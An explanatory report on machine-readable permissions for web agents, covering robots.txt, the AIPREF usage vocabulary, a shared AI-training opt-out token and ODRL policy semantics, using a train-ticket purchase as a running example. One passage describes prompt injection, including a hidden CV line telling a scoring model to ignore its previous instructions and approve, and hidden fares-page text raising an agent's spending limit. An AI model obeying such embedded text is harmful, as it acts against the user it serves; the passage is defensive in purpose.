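# Machine-readable permissions and norms in agent communication protocols

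## What is a machine-readable permission?

A machine-readable permission is a statement of what software may do, in a form that other software can interpret without a person's help. Website owners publish such statements in files, servers attach them to the pages they send, and users give them to software as tokens that grant access to only some services. The best-known kind is robots.txt, a text file dating from 1994 in which a site's owner lists the paths that crawlers may visit. Crawlers mostly read, but newer software also fills in forms, spends money and passes work on to other software, and people have begun to write permissions for those actions too.

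An *agent* here is software that takes several steps on someone's behalf, today usually with a large language model choosing the steps. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used products, and its criteria for including them were fairly demanding. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal (in practice, make at least three calls to outside tools on its own), change things in its environment, and handle vague instructions. An agent's *operator* is the company or person that runs it and decides which rules it follows. A *protocol* is an agreed format for messages between programs, along with what the messages mean and how the recipient should respond. Most of these schemes build on HTTP, the protocol browsers and websites use to exchange pages.

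Automated visitors are now common enough for the rules to matter. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a count by Cloudflare, whose network serves millions of websites, in which bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. The French technology group Thales estimates that bots overtook people in 2023. The two dates differ so much partly because no company sees the whole web. Crawlers that collect training data still make up most AI traffic, but traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, presumably from a small base.

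### A train ticket for 80 euros

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to buy a train ticket for at most 80 euros. The agent hands the search for trains and fares to a second agent. The owner of the ticket site allows automated searching, wants a person to confirm any payment, and forbids training AI models on the site's pages.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file in which site owners list what agents may do on their pages. It gives the example of a travel assistant that may check seats but may not pay without human approval.

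Each rule in the example is a *norm*, which is a permission, prohibition or duty addressed to some party. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (Iannella and Villata, 2018), a web standard for writing terms of use, defines a permission as the ability to perform an action on an asset, a prohibition as the inability to do so, and a duty as the obligation to perform an agreed action. A constraint, such as a ceiling of 80 euros, narrows a norm, and a group of norms in one document makes a *policy*. "Inability" is an odd word for a prohibition, because a written refusal leaves a crawler no less able to copy a page. It is safer to think of a prohibition as an instruction not to do something, and to ask separately whether anything prevents the action.

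Iannella and Villata also distinguish an offer, which sets out terms without granting anything, from an agreement, which names both the party granting permission and the party receiving it. The ticket site's rules resemble an offer, because the owner doesn't know of the traveller or either agent. The traveller's instruction is closer to an agreement.

| Rule | Who sets it | Who should follow it | What it concerns |
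|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may search trains and fares | Site owner | Any agent | Access |
| The second agent may search, and do nothing else | First agent, for the traveller | Second agent | Access |
| Spend at most 80 euros | Traveller | First agent | Action |
| A person must confirm payment | Site owner | Whichever agent pays | Action |
| No AI training on the pages | Site owner | Anyone who obtains the pages | Later use |

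An *access rule* covers what an agent may fetch or invoke. An action rule covers steps that change something in the world, which in this example is a payment. A *usage limit* covers what may happen to something after somebody obtains it, possibly months later and on a computer the site owner never deals with. The second row is a case of *delegation*, in which one party gives another the authority to act for it. The site owner may see only a request from an unfamiliar program.

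*Consent* is a person's agreement to a particular act, and the fourth row requires it. It is not entirely clear when the person must give it. *HTTP Semantics*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, allows a setting the user chose in advance to count as confirmation where HTTP requires a user to confirm an automated action. By the same reasoning, the traveller confirmed the payment when naming the price, before any ticket was found. A site owner who expected someone to look at a checkout page and press a button would not accept that. The file that Marro and colleagues propose has a marker for human confirmation, but in their examples its value is just *true*, which doesn't specify which person must confirm or how recently.

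*Provenance* is a record of where content or an instruction came from and what happened to it on the way. In the example, the provenance of both content and instructions matters. The second agent's only evidence that a traveller exists is the first agent's claim, and the site owner has even less evidence.

### What passes between an agent and a website

To look up fares, the second agent sends an HTTP request. The request names a method (GET, to fetch something) and a target address, and it can include header fields, short labelled lines of extra information. The server responds with a numeric status code, its own header fields and usually some content. As Fielding and colleagues note, HTTP hides what happens behind the interface, so the standard can specify only the form of messages, their intended meaning and the behaviour expected of recipients. An HTTP response can therefore carry a ban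 on AI training, but the training happens outside the exchange of messages, where HTTP cannot control it.

The User-Agent header field contains the name of the software making the request. (HTTP uses "user agent" for any program that starts a request, including the software in a light bulb, which is much broader than "agent" in this report.) The programmer can write anything in this field. Fielding and colleagues discourage using another program's name, but a server cannot tell from the header alone whether the name is accurate. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 7 had published stable User-Agent strings together with the network addresses a site would need to verify them, and 6 used strings like those of the Chrome browser.

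A *digital signature* is harder to fake. The operator keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. The agent's software uses the private key to compute a short string from the message. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key produced the string and that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message since. In the same survey, only one product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests this way. A valid signature shows that the request was signed with OpenAI's key, but not that a traveller agreed to anything.

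An *access token* is a string that a service issues to a program, which then presents it with each request instead of a password. The token usually has an expiry date and a *scope*, the named set of actions it allows. The ticket site's owner could issue a token that gives access to the search pages but not the checkout. Some tokens are also capabilities, which give whoever holds them the right to use the thing they name.

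*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation* determines what that party may do. HTTP has a status code for each kind of failure, but the codes' names are confusing. Code 401, "Unauthorized", mostly concerns authentication, because it means the request lacked valid credentials. A server should return code 403, "Forbidden", when the client's credentials are valid but insufficient. If the second agent presented its search-only token at the checkout, it should get a 403.

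None of these checks deals with *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This can work because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given, and enforces no boundary between the recruiter's words and the candidate's. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attacker can still reliably succeed against models that had looked robust in public tests.

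Hidden text on a fares page could make the traveller's agent treat 200 euros as the new limit. The agent would then request a ticket the traveller never agreed to, using its real signature and a valid token. David C advises putting the limits in ordinary software outside the model. For the traveller, that might mean a payment card that declines anything over 80 euros. Permission files are vulnerable too. Marro and colleagues let site owners write some rules in plain English for the model to read, and they warn that a hostile owner could use that text for prompt injection.

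### From stating a rule to proving what happened

People can rely on a rule only if someone states it, someone attaches it to a thing or a message, the recipient's software reads it, someone enforces it, and someone can later prove what happened. Standards bodies often take on only some of these five steps. The *AI Preferences (aipref)* charter from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, commits a working group to a vocabulary for preferences about AI, ways of attaching them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. The charter excludes technical enforcement, protocols for authenticating or authorising crawlers, and the auditing of AI training.

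The ticket site's ban on training is a good test because it is easy to state but can go wrong at every later step. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft from that working group, defines separate categories for training a generative model, feeding material into one, and search. The owner writes `train-ai=n` and leaves the other two categories unstated, so the ban does not shut out the agents that the owner wants to let search.

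*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) lets a site state the rule in either a response header field, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, or a line with the same wording in robots.txt. Both are separate from the page, so if someone saves a fares page and passes the copy on, the next recipient gets it without the rule. Embedding the preference in the file would avoid that, but the draft defines no method for doing so, and plain text has no standard place to put it.

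The labels are case-sensitive, so if an owner types `Train-AI=n`, the parser fails and the owner's preference is treated as "unknown". A crawler may also keep a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, and a ban that the owner adds later does not apply to pages the crawler has already fetched.

Software can read the ban correctly and still not follow it. Keller and Thomson state plainly that the recipient chooses whether to follow a preference, and that preferences are not a security mechanism. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, likewise says that robots.txt rules are not access authorisation, and recommends measures such as HTTP authentication for owners who need real control. A published statement of this sort is a *signal*, which announces what somebody wants but does not enforce it. Enforcement has to come from the site's server, which can refuse a request, or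 from the agent's own software, which can refuse to make one. Marro and colleagues built a library for the agent's software that can check each click against the site's file before the browser carries it out, but it works only while the operator leaves it switched on. Neither approach does much to enforce the training ban, because an operator with permission to fetch a page for search already has the page.

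Violations can also be hard to prove. The site's logs can show which program fetched which page and when, but not what happened to the copy, and any evidence of training is in the operator's records. The payment rule is easier to enforce, because the site can refuse to complete a sale until somebody ticks a confirmation box. But the site's records will show only that the box was ticked, not whether the agent ticked it.

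Site owners can also enforce rules they have never stated. Many use firewalls that block anything that looks automated. Marro and colleagues object that these tools leave a well-behaved agent guessing what it did wrong, and block useful software along with harmful software.

### What oversight means

Oversight here means that people can see, attribute, limit, stop and correct what agents do. These people include the traveller, who wants to know what the agent is buying; the site owner, who wants to know whose agent is at the checkout; and the operator, who may have to answer to both.

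Staufer and colleagues recorded how much of this the 30 products provided at the end of 2025, using public documents and developers' comments without testing the products. Ten gave users a detailed trace of each action. Twelve offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. Attribution, which in the example means connecting a purchase to an agent, its operator and the traveller, was weaker, with 21 products having no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Some products limited what an agent could do alone, and four browser agents asked for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Correction is the least visible of the five in such a survey because it depends on whether the traveller can later cancel the wrong ticket, recover the money, and change the instruction that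 led to the mistake.

Permissions help with these tasks mainly by giving people something to compare an agent's conduct with. A trace that shows a payment of 95 euros is evidence of a breach only if there is also a record of the 80-euro limit. Even with both records, the comparison may come too late to stop the payment. Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that gave users no way to intervene between the request and the finished task, so a traveller using one would learn of the 95-euro charge only after paying.

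## How does robots.txt work, and can it limit what content is used for?

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994 because crawlers were overwhelming a website he ran. According to Illyes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, search engines adopted the idea, and it served as a de facto standard for more than 20 years. In September 2022 the IETF published it as the technical document RFC 9309. Koster and colleagues added a formal grammar and instructions for handling errors and caching, so different crawlers should now interpret the same file the same way.

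The standard addresses crawlers. Operators disagree about whether it also covers software that loads a page because a person asked for it.

### How a crawler reads the file

The file is always at the top of the site, at `/robots.txt`, and covers only that host, so rules at `www.example.com` don't apply to `shop.example.com`. The file contains groups of rules. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines that name crawlers, followed by Allow and Disallow lines that each give a path.

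A crawler first looks for groups with its own name, ignoring capitalization, and merges them if there are several. If no group names it, the crawler uses the group marked `*`. If that group is missing too, it may fetch anything.

The crawler then compares the address of the page it wants to fetch with every path in its group, starting from the first character. The rule with the longest matching path applies, regardless of its position in the file. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule match equally well, the Allow rule applies. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

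Suppose the owner of the ticket site publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout

User-agent: FareBot
Disallow: /fares
Allow: /fares/summer
```

| Crawler | Page it wants | Matching rules in its group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FareBot | `/fares/winter` | Disallow `/fares` | Stay out |
| FareBot | `/fares/summer/paris` | Disallow `/fares` (6 characters), Allow `/fares/summer` (13) | May fetch |
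| FareBot | `/checkout` | None | May fetch |
| OtherBot | `/checkout` | Disallow `/checkout` | Stay out |
| OtherBot | `/fares/winter` | None | May fetch |

The third row is probably a mistake by the owner, who presumably wanted every crawler to stay out of the checkout. A crawler with its own group ignores the `*` group, so the owner has to repeat the checkout rule for FareBot. People are also often surprised that a rule matches the beginning of an address, so `Disallow: /fares` also covers `/fares-archive`. Adding a dollar sign (`/fares$`) restricts the rule to that exact address.

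If a crawler requests robots.txt and gets a status code between 400 and 499, such as 404 for a missing page, it may fetch anything on the site. That range includes 401 and 403, so under the standard, a site whose owner accidentally puts robots.txt behind a password is treated as having no rules. A code between 500 and 599 means that the server has failed, and the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. If the failure lasts a long time, such as the 30 days suggested in the standard, the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy.

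### Names that stand for uses

In robots.txt, a User-agent line identifies a crawler and a path identifies part of a site, but no field states what the content may be used for. This matters when one crawler collects pages for several purposes. According to Google, a rule for Googlebot affects Google Search, Images, Video, News and Discover. If the owner of the ticket site wants to appear in search results but doesn't want Google to train models on the fares pages, blocking Googlebot is too broad because it would also affect search.

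AI companies came up with workarounds in 2023. Maginative reported in *How to Block or Include Your Website Content in Microsoft Bing Chat* that OpenAI had introduced GPTBot, a crawler that site owners could block by name in robots.txt. GPTBot collects training data, so blocking it roughly amounts to refusing training. Microsoft reused two existing page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which originally controlled stored copies of pages.

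Google created a name, Google-Extended, that no crawler uses. Google's existing crawlers fetch pages as before, and the company then checks the rules for Google-Extended to decide what it may do with those pages. A site owner who searches the server logs for Google-Extended will therefore find nothing. A name that appears on a User-agent line but stands for a use of the content is a *policy token*.

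Google-Extended covers both training Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and *grounding*, which means giving a model web pages to draw on when it answers a question. It has no effect on AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google's search engine (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). Google has a separate setting for those in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, and other companies' crawlers can't read that setting.

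Each of these names works at only one company, so a site owner has to keep a list and add to it whenever a new crawler appears. Kessler (2026) notes in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that when sites stopped updating their lists, they left gaps that firms selling web data could point to.

It is hard to say how many owners write such rules. Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025) says "almost all" websites have a robots.txt file, but adds that most publishing software creates the file automatically, so having one is little evidence of what the owner wants. In mid-2025, Cloudflare found a robots.txt file on only about 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains on its network. Fewer than one in ten disallowed GPTBot. Some of the difference between Google's and Cloudflare's figures may come from popular domains that serve other software rather than pages for people to read.

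An older audit, *Consent in Crisis* by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, weighted sites by how much text they contribute to AI training and found heavier restrictions. It examined 14,000 web domains in 2024 and found that within a single year, robots.txt rules had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, and at least 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Although refusals were rare across the web, they were common among the publishers whose text AI companies most wanted.

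### A vocabulary for uses

The IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group is trying to have sites name uses of their content instead of companies. Its September 2026 draft, by Keller and Thomson, defines three categories of use and was still current in late November.

*AI training* (`train-ai`) means using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. It doesn't include training models that only classify, rank or score, so a photographer who refuses AI training has not refused the use of portraits to train a face-recognition system.

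*AI use* (`ai-use`) means giving a generative model content that the user did not directly provide. It is AI use if the second agent in the train ticket example finds a fares page and passes it to a model, but not if the traveller pastes the page's text into the conversation. The working group has not decided whether it is AI use when the traveller pastes only the address, which is an important question for agents.

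*Search* (`search`) covers applications whose main purpose is to pick out pages and send people to them. Results must link to the original, and any excerpts must be meant to help people judge whether a result is relevant. AI-written summaries don't qualify. Permission for search includes permission to train AI models on the pages, as long as only the search application uses those models. This category also overrides the others, so an owner who writes `train-ai=n, search=y` refuses training in general but allows it for search engines' internal models.

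For each category, a recipient arrives at one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. The value is unknown when the owner hasn't mentioned the category. Keller and Thomson take no position on how a recipient should treat an unknown value.

When a recipient finds two statements about the same page, a single "disallowed" outweighs any number of "allowed" statements, and "allowed" outweighs silence, unless the parties have another way to resolve conflicts. For example, if the ticket site's robots.txt has the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y` and the server sends its press pages with the header `Content-Usage: train-ai=y, ai-use=y`, the combined result for those pages is `train-ai=n, search=y, ai-use=y`.

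| Category | robots.txt | Header on press pages | Result for press pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| `train-ai` | Disallowed | Allowed | Disallowed |
| `ai-use` | Unknown | Allowed | Allowed |
| `search` | Allowed | Unknown | Allowed |

The owner presumably meant the press pages as an exception to the ban on training, and the rule defeats that intention. The rule makes more sense when the statements come from different people. A photographer may refuse training while the site that hosts the photographs allows it, and the recipient often can't tell who made which statement, because a line in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server. Following the stricter statement protects the photographer. A contract can override either statement, so a publisher that publicly refuses everyone can still license the same pages privately to one company.

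If the owner writes `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` in a single statement, the last value counts and training is allowed. The same two values in separate statements would forbid training.

Keller and Thomson warn that no part of the draft reflects a consensus of the working group. Almost no one uses the scheme. As of 22 August, Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026), a page from a company that sells website audits, listed no deployments beyond the authors' own demonstrations. By then, the companion draft by Illyes and Thomson, which defines the header and the robots.txt line, had lapsed.

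Cloudflare had already launched its own scheme, Content Signals, in September 2025. It too adds a line to robots.txt, such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, and has a third label, `ai-input`, for material a model uses when it answers. The three labels correspond closely to AIPREF's, except that `ai-train` covers training any AI model, while AIPREF's category covers only generative models. Cloudflare added the line to more than 3.8 million domains whose robots.txt files it managed, allowing search, refusing training and leaving `ai-input` unset. That is far more sites than AIPREF has reached, though the number reflects Cloudflare's default settings more than decisions by individual owners.

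Both schemes introduce a new kind of line that older software cannot interpret. Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's parser drops lines it does not recognise.

### One token for four companies

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared way to refuse AI training, which avoids that problem by adding no new kind of line. It comes from a short draft that Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, submitted to the IETF the same day. Kevin Kelley is an engineer at Anthropic. The idea is essentially Google-Extended for everybody: a policy token that names a use and belongs to no particular company. Kelley's example looks like this:

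```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Paths are matched as in any other group. For `/press-kit/logo.png`, the Allow line matches 11 characters and the Disallow line matches one, so the Allow line wins. This means that the owner is in favour of training on the logo, whereas in an ordinary group it would mean that a crawler may fetch it. Older software treats `__usage_ai-training` as the name of an unfamiliar crawler and skips the group. Some parsers match names loosely, as Kessler explains, and the double underscore makes an accidental match unlikely.

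The token does not stop anyone from fetching a page. A training crawler that respects it may still download the whole site. Owners who want to prevent that need separate rules for each crawler or a block on their servers.

Under Kelley's draft, the `*` group never matches the token, so a site that blocks all crawlers with `Disallow: /` has still expressed no preference about training. No site had expressed one when the draft came out, because no existing robots.txt file mentioned the token. Kessler concludes that, for companies that buy web data, a supplier's promise to respect robots.txt now covers crawling but leaves the question of training open.

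The four companies plan to interpret the same line differently, and by early November none had said that it already supported the line.

| Company | Start | What a refusal covers | Existing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI | Google-Extended stays, and overrides the shared token |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training only, with a separate setting for grounding | NoArchive and NoCache stop counting for AI on 1 March 2027 |
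| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational" generative AI training | Rules for its crawlers stay |
| Anthropic | No date | Training, as Kelley's draft defines it | No announced change |

A refusal through the shared token has the broadest effect at Google. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes the company's announcement that it will treat such a refusal as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site mentions Google-Extended explicitly. Since Google-Extended also covers grounding, an owner who only wanted to stop training will drop out of Gemini's grounded answers too. Kessler suggests adding an explicit Allow for Google-Extended to get back in, but Google-Extended controls both uses together, so the Allow would presumably permit training again. Sasson searched Google's crawler documentation for a way to refuse one use and allow the other, and found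 none. Google's *Changelog* records a new page on 24 November, meant to explain better what Google-Extended covers.

*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes separate settings for training and for grounding, which is the use of a page's content to support an AI answer. A middle option lets Microsoft's own products draw on a page but keeps it out of the grounding services Microsoft offers to third parties. An owner can refuse training and still have Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite the site.

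From 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference, which expires on 30 September 2027. Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores all the old tags there. Sasson points out that an owner who converts a few pages first therefore removes protection from all the pages not yet converted.

Microsoft also lets a tag on a single page override the site's robots.txt. If the ticket site refuses training in general but allows it on the press pages, Microsoft follows the more specific statement and may train on those pages. Under AIPREF's rule for combining statements, the refusal would take precedence, so the same two statements could produce opposite results at different companies.

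OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives little detail. It refers to "foundational generative AI training", which could be read as excluding later fine-tuning of a finished model, although the AIPREF definition includes any change to a model's learned parameters. OpenAI has promised another update when it implements the token. Sasson notes that OpenAI has not explained which rule applies if an owner refuses training through the token but allows GPTBot.

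Press reports disagree about Anthropic's position. Sasson writes that the company had announced nothing, while *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) counts it among the four backers. Both are partly right, because Anthropic made the commitment in a message from Kelley to the working group's mailing list. Kelley wrote that Anthropic had already started implementing support, but gave no date.

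### Objections to the token

The most detailed criticism comes from Alissa Cooper, who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), she objects that the token covers training just as the industry has turned its attention to what models read when they answer. The token also leaves out search. Google and Microsoft have almost the whole web search market, and a search token would have let any site ask, in a few lines, to be used for search but not for training.

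Google answers that site owners can benefit from the training definition now, while discussion of the rest of the vocabulary continues. That is a fair argument for AI use, since the working group is still debating what that category should contain. It is much weaker for search, because by Cooper's account the group has mostly agreed on the search definition, at least provisionally. Microsoft's grounding setting provides some of the missing control, but only at Microsoft.

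Another complaint is that the burden falls on the owner. An owner who has never heard of the token has expressed no preference, and companies will probably go on training on their pages. Under AIPREF, a missing preference counts as "unknown", which isn't permission, and whether a company may train on such material is a legal question. But "unknown" has the same effect for an owner as "allowed" unless a company chooses to treat them differently, and none of the four has said it will.

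The rule that `*` never matches is defensible because owners often block paths to save bandwidth or keep junk out of search results, and such blocks are weak evidence of their views on AI. The rule is harder to defend when a site blocks every crawler from every page. A crawler that obeyed such a block would never have the pages to train on, so the lack of a recorded preference matters mainly when a company gets copies from somebody else.

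Cooper also worries about how the token was introduced. Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and more than 1,000 individual drafts arrive each year. The working group had already adopted two other drafts, one of which contained a similar mechanism. If site owners change their files to suit four large companies, the token may become the standard in practice whatever the group decides. She adds that OpenAI has contributed very little to the group's work, although its announcement refers to "continued participation".

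However, robots.txt itself spread this way, decades before the IETF standardised it. The group's own drafts had produced no working deployments after nearly two years, and Cooper acknowledges that many existing crawlers could read the token sooner than the alternative. The objection is strongest on details such as whether a general block should count or how broadly a refusal should apply. These choices affect publishers who had no part in Kelley's draft, and they will be difficult to reverse once millions of files depend on them.

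Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that the token, like other signals, is voluntary. Model developers do face some outside pressure, since most of the largest American and European ones have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow machine-readable preferences.

Content from third-party scrapers is harder to deal with. AI companies get some of their content from scraping firms, which may use the same software to gather pages for live answers, search indexes and training datasets. A site owner who refuses training may still be happy for a scraper to fetch pages for a live answer. If the scraping firm keeps the copy and later sells it as training data, the buyer gets no record of the refusal. Kessler advises buyers to ask whether a supplier's software reads the token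 and whether the supplier can state the purpose of each request.

Because the token concerns use, a company that buys a dataset could also take the web addresses in it and check each site's robots.txt before training. This works only if the dataset still records where every page came from, and it misses copies that other sites have reposted under their own addresses. OpenAI's announcement does not mention purchased data.

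## What can rights languages and permission files say that robots.txt cannot?

A rule in robots.txt pairs a crawler's name with some paths. The AIPREF categories add uses such as training, but they can't express a price, a deadline or a condition such as "only if a person confirms". Rights languages can express all of these, and the best known is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Several newer file formats deal with software that clicks buttons and fills in forms on other people's websites, which ODRL's designers probably didn't have in mind.

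### How an ODRL policy is built

ODRL comes from digital rights management, the technology that film and music companies use to stop customers from copying what they buy. Renato Iannella edited an early version, IPR Systems' *Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL)* (2000), as a proposal for a W3C working group on the subject. This history may explain why the 2018 standard defines a prohibition as an "inability", since a music player with built-in rights management could block a song from playing.

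Each rule in a policy connects a few standard parts. The *asset* is the thing the rule concerns, such as a file or a service. A *party* is a person, organisation or piece of software with a role in the rule. The assigner issues the rule and the assignee receives it. The *action* is what the assignee may, must or must not do, and every action falls under either `use` or `transfer`. A *constraint* compares two values, such as today's date and a closing date. A duty attached to a permission is a condition that somebody must meet first. Owners can also specify what should happen after a breach. In one of Iannella and Villata's examples, an organisation that breaks the rules by indexing a dataset must then anonymise it.

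The ticket site's rules might look like this if the owner also wants to limit automated purchases to a trial that runs until the end of 2026. The example leaves out the opening line that links to ODRL's definitions and uses short names where a real policy would use full web addresses.

```
{
  "@type": "Offer",
  "uid": "ex:policy-1",
  "profile": "ex:ticket-terms",
  "assigner": "ex:ticket-site",
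  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "permission": [
    { "target": "ex:fares", "action": "ex:search" },
    { "target": "ex:checkout", "action": "ex:pay",
      "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "dateTime",
                       "operator": "lt",
                       "rightOperand": "2027-01-01" }],
      "duty": [{ "action": "ex:confirm",
                 "assignee": "ex:customer" }] }
  ],
  "prohibition": [
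    { "target": "ex:fares", "action": "ex:train-ai" }
  ]
}
```

No rules conflict in this policy, but the `conflict` line would matter if the owner had permitted `use` of the fares pages instead of only searching. Training is a kind of use, so the permission would contradict the ban on training. The ban overrides the permission if `conflict` is set to `prohibit`, while `perm` lets anyone train on the pages. If the owner leaves the line out, it defaults to `invalid`, and the contradiction voids the whole policy.

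### Evaluating one request

An *evaluator* is software that works out whether a policy permits an action. According to a W3C community group's draft on ODRL's formal semantics, it needs the policy, the request, and a "state of the world", which is a record of relevant facts and past actions. Suppose the first agent tries to pay for a ticket on 5 December 2026, and the record is empty.

1. The evaluator checks that it knows the profile, `ex:ticket-terms`, which defines the terms that are not part of standard ODRL.
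2. It looks for a permission with the same action and asset. The payment permission matches, and because it names no assignee, it applies to any agent.
3. It checks the constraint. The date is before 1 January 2027, so the constraint is satisfied.
4. It checks the duty. The record contains no confirmation by the customer, so the duty is unfulfilled and the permission is inactive.
5. It finds no other permission for the payment and denies the request.

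| Attempt | Record | Constraint | Duty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on 5 December 2026 | Empty | Satisfied | Unfulfilled | Deny |
| Pay on 5 December 2026 | Customer has confirmed | Satisfied | Fulfilled | Permit |
| Pay on 5 January 2027 | Customer has confirmed | Not satisfied | Fulfilled | Deny |

In the second case the evaluator also checks the prohibition, which concerns training on the fares pages and doesn't affect a payment.

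### Where evaluation gets stuck

The example assumes that the evaluator knows what `ex:pay` and `ex:train-ai` mean, but the ticket site made those terms up. Iannella and Villata require software that doesn't recognise a policy's profile to stop processing the policy, so an agent that doesn't know the site's profile could not even use the permission to search. A robots.txt parser, by contrast, skips a line it doesn't recognise and applies the rest.

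A shared vocabulary would help, and W3C (2026) announced the first draft of one, an AI vocabulary for ODRL, on 27 May. An example in the draft permits AI training on a dataset only for "Research and Development". In notes that W3C (2026) published for a meeting on 1 June, members were still asking whether "data mining" was the right name for the broadest category, and they planned to discuss what happens to data after an AI system has processed it.

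Even with agreed terms, an evaluator can only use the facts it is given, and the agent supplies any purpose that a request may include. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) treats a condition as false when the relevant value is missing, so the wording of a policy can change the result. Suppose one policy permits all use of a page but prohibits use for training, and another permits use only for search. Most people would read the two as equally strict about training. If an agent states no purpose, however, the first policy allows the request because the prohibition doesn't match, while the second refuses it. Either policy would allow a request from an agent that lied about its purpose.

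Later reuse is even harder to check. Salas and colleagues assume that an event missing from the record did not happen. This is reasonable inside a company that logs everything its staff do with a dataset. But on the open web, the ticket site's record will never contain a training run at an AI company, so the evaluator will report that the ban on training was respected.

Duties that fall due after access cause a different problem. *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, a paper by Bonatti, Fornara and Harth for a W3C workshop in July 2026, gives the example of a rule that a company may collect personal data but must delete it within a month. ODRL treats a permission's duty as a precondition, so the company would have to delete the data before collecting it. One could read the standard as requiring only a promise to delete, but ODRL has no formal way to record the promise.

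Bonatti and colleagues list seven such issues, and several would affect the ticket site. One is whether a duty must be fulfilled once or every time the permission is used. Under the W3C draft, a duty is fulfilled if the record contains a matching action. If the customer confirms one purchase on Monday, the evaluator will find that confirmation again on Tuesday, and the agent can keep buying tickets without a new one until the trial ends. This rule suits a website where people register once and then read freely, but it works poorly for payments. ODRL has no standard way for an owner to specify whether a duty applies once or every time.

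Conditions on duties are another issue. In one of the W3C draft's examples, a customer may play a song, with a duty to pay 5 euros that applies on Sundays. According to the draft, the duty is inactive on a Tuesday, so the customer can listen for free. But under the wording of the 2018 standard, a duty is fulfilled only if its constraints are satisfied *and* its action has been carried out. Taken literally, this would prevent anyone from playing the song on a Tuesday, even after paying.

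ODRL also has no setting for whether actions that a policy doesn't mention are allowed. In robots.txt, they are. Bonatti and colleagues provisionally assume that they are forbidden in ODRL, as do Salas and colleagues, while the W3C draft makes the default an optional input to the evaluator. If a policy doesn't mention saving a fare for later, one evaluator could therefore allow it and another forbid it.

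Finally, ODRL provides no way to specify which actions a policy governs. Paying 95 euros could comply with the ticket site's policy but break the traveller's 80-euro limit. Bonatti and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a content provider that demands a payment and a bank whose policy may forbid it.

### What formal semantics can settle

Researchers have been trying to replace the standard's prose with definitions that leave less room for interpretation. Salas and colleagues turn a policy into a database query over a log of events. In the basic version, the log violates the policy if at least one of these statements is true:

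- some event matches no permission;
- some event matches a prohibition;
- some obligation has no event that matches it.

People who apply these definitions to the same log will get the same answer, but researchers don't all use the same definitions. In an example from Salas and colleagues, a policy obliges Bob to read a book but contains no permission to read it. If Bob reads it, he fulfils the obligation but violates the policy. Bonatti and colleagues treat any action that fulfils an obligation as compliant, so under their definitions Bob has not violated the policy.

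The more useful result is probably a way to compare two policies before anyone exchanges data. Salas and colleagues write p ⊑ p′ when every log that satisfies policy p also satisfies policy p′. If p is what an agent proposes to do and p′ is what the owner allows, the proposal is acceptable exactly when p ⊑ p′. For simple policies whose rules don't contradict one another, software needs to check only that the owner permits everything the agent asks to do and that the agent explicitly accepts every obligation the owner sets. If the owner permits searching fares but not training on them, a proposal to search on weekdays would pass, but a proposal to search and train would fail. UPCAST, a European project, uses Salas and colleagues' implementation to help buyers and sellers negotiate in data marketplaces.

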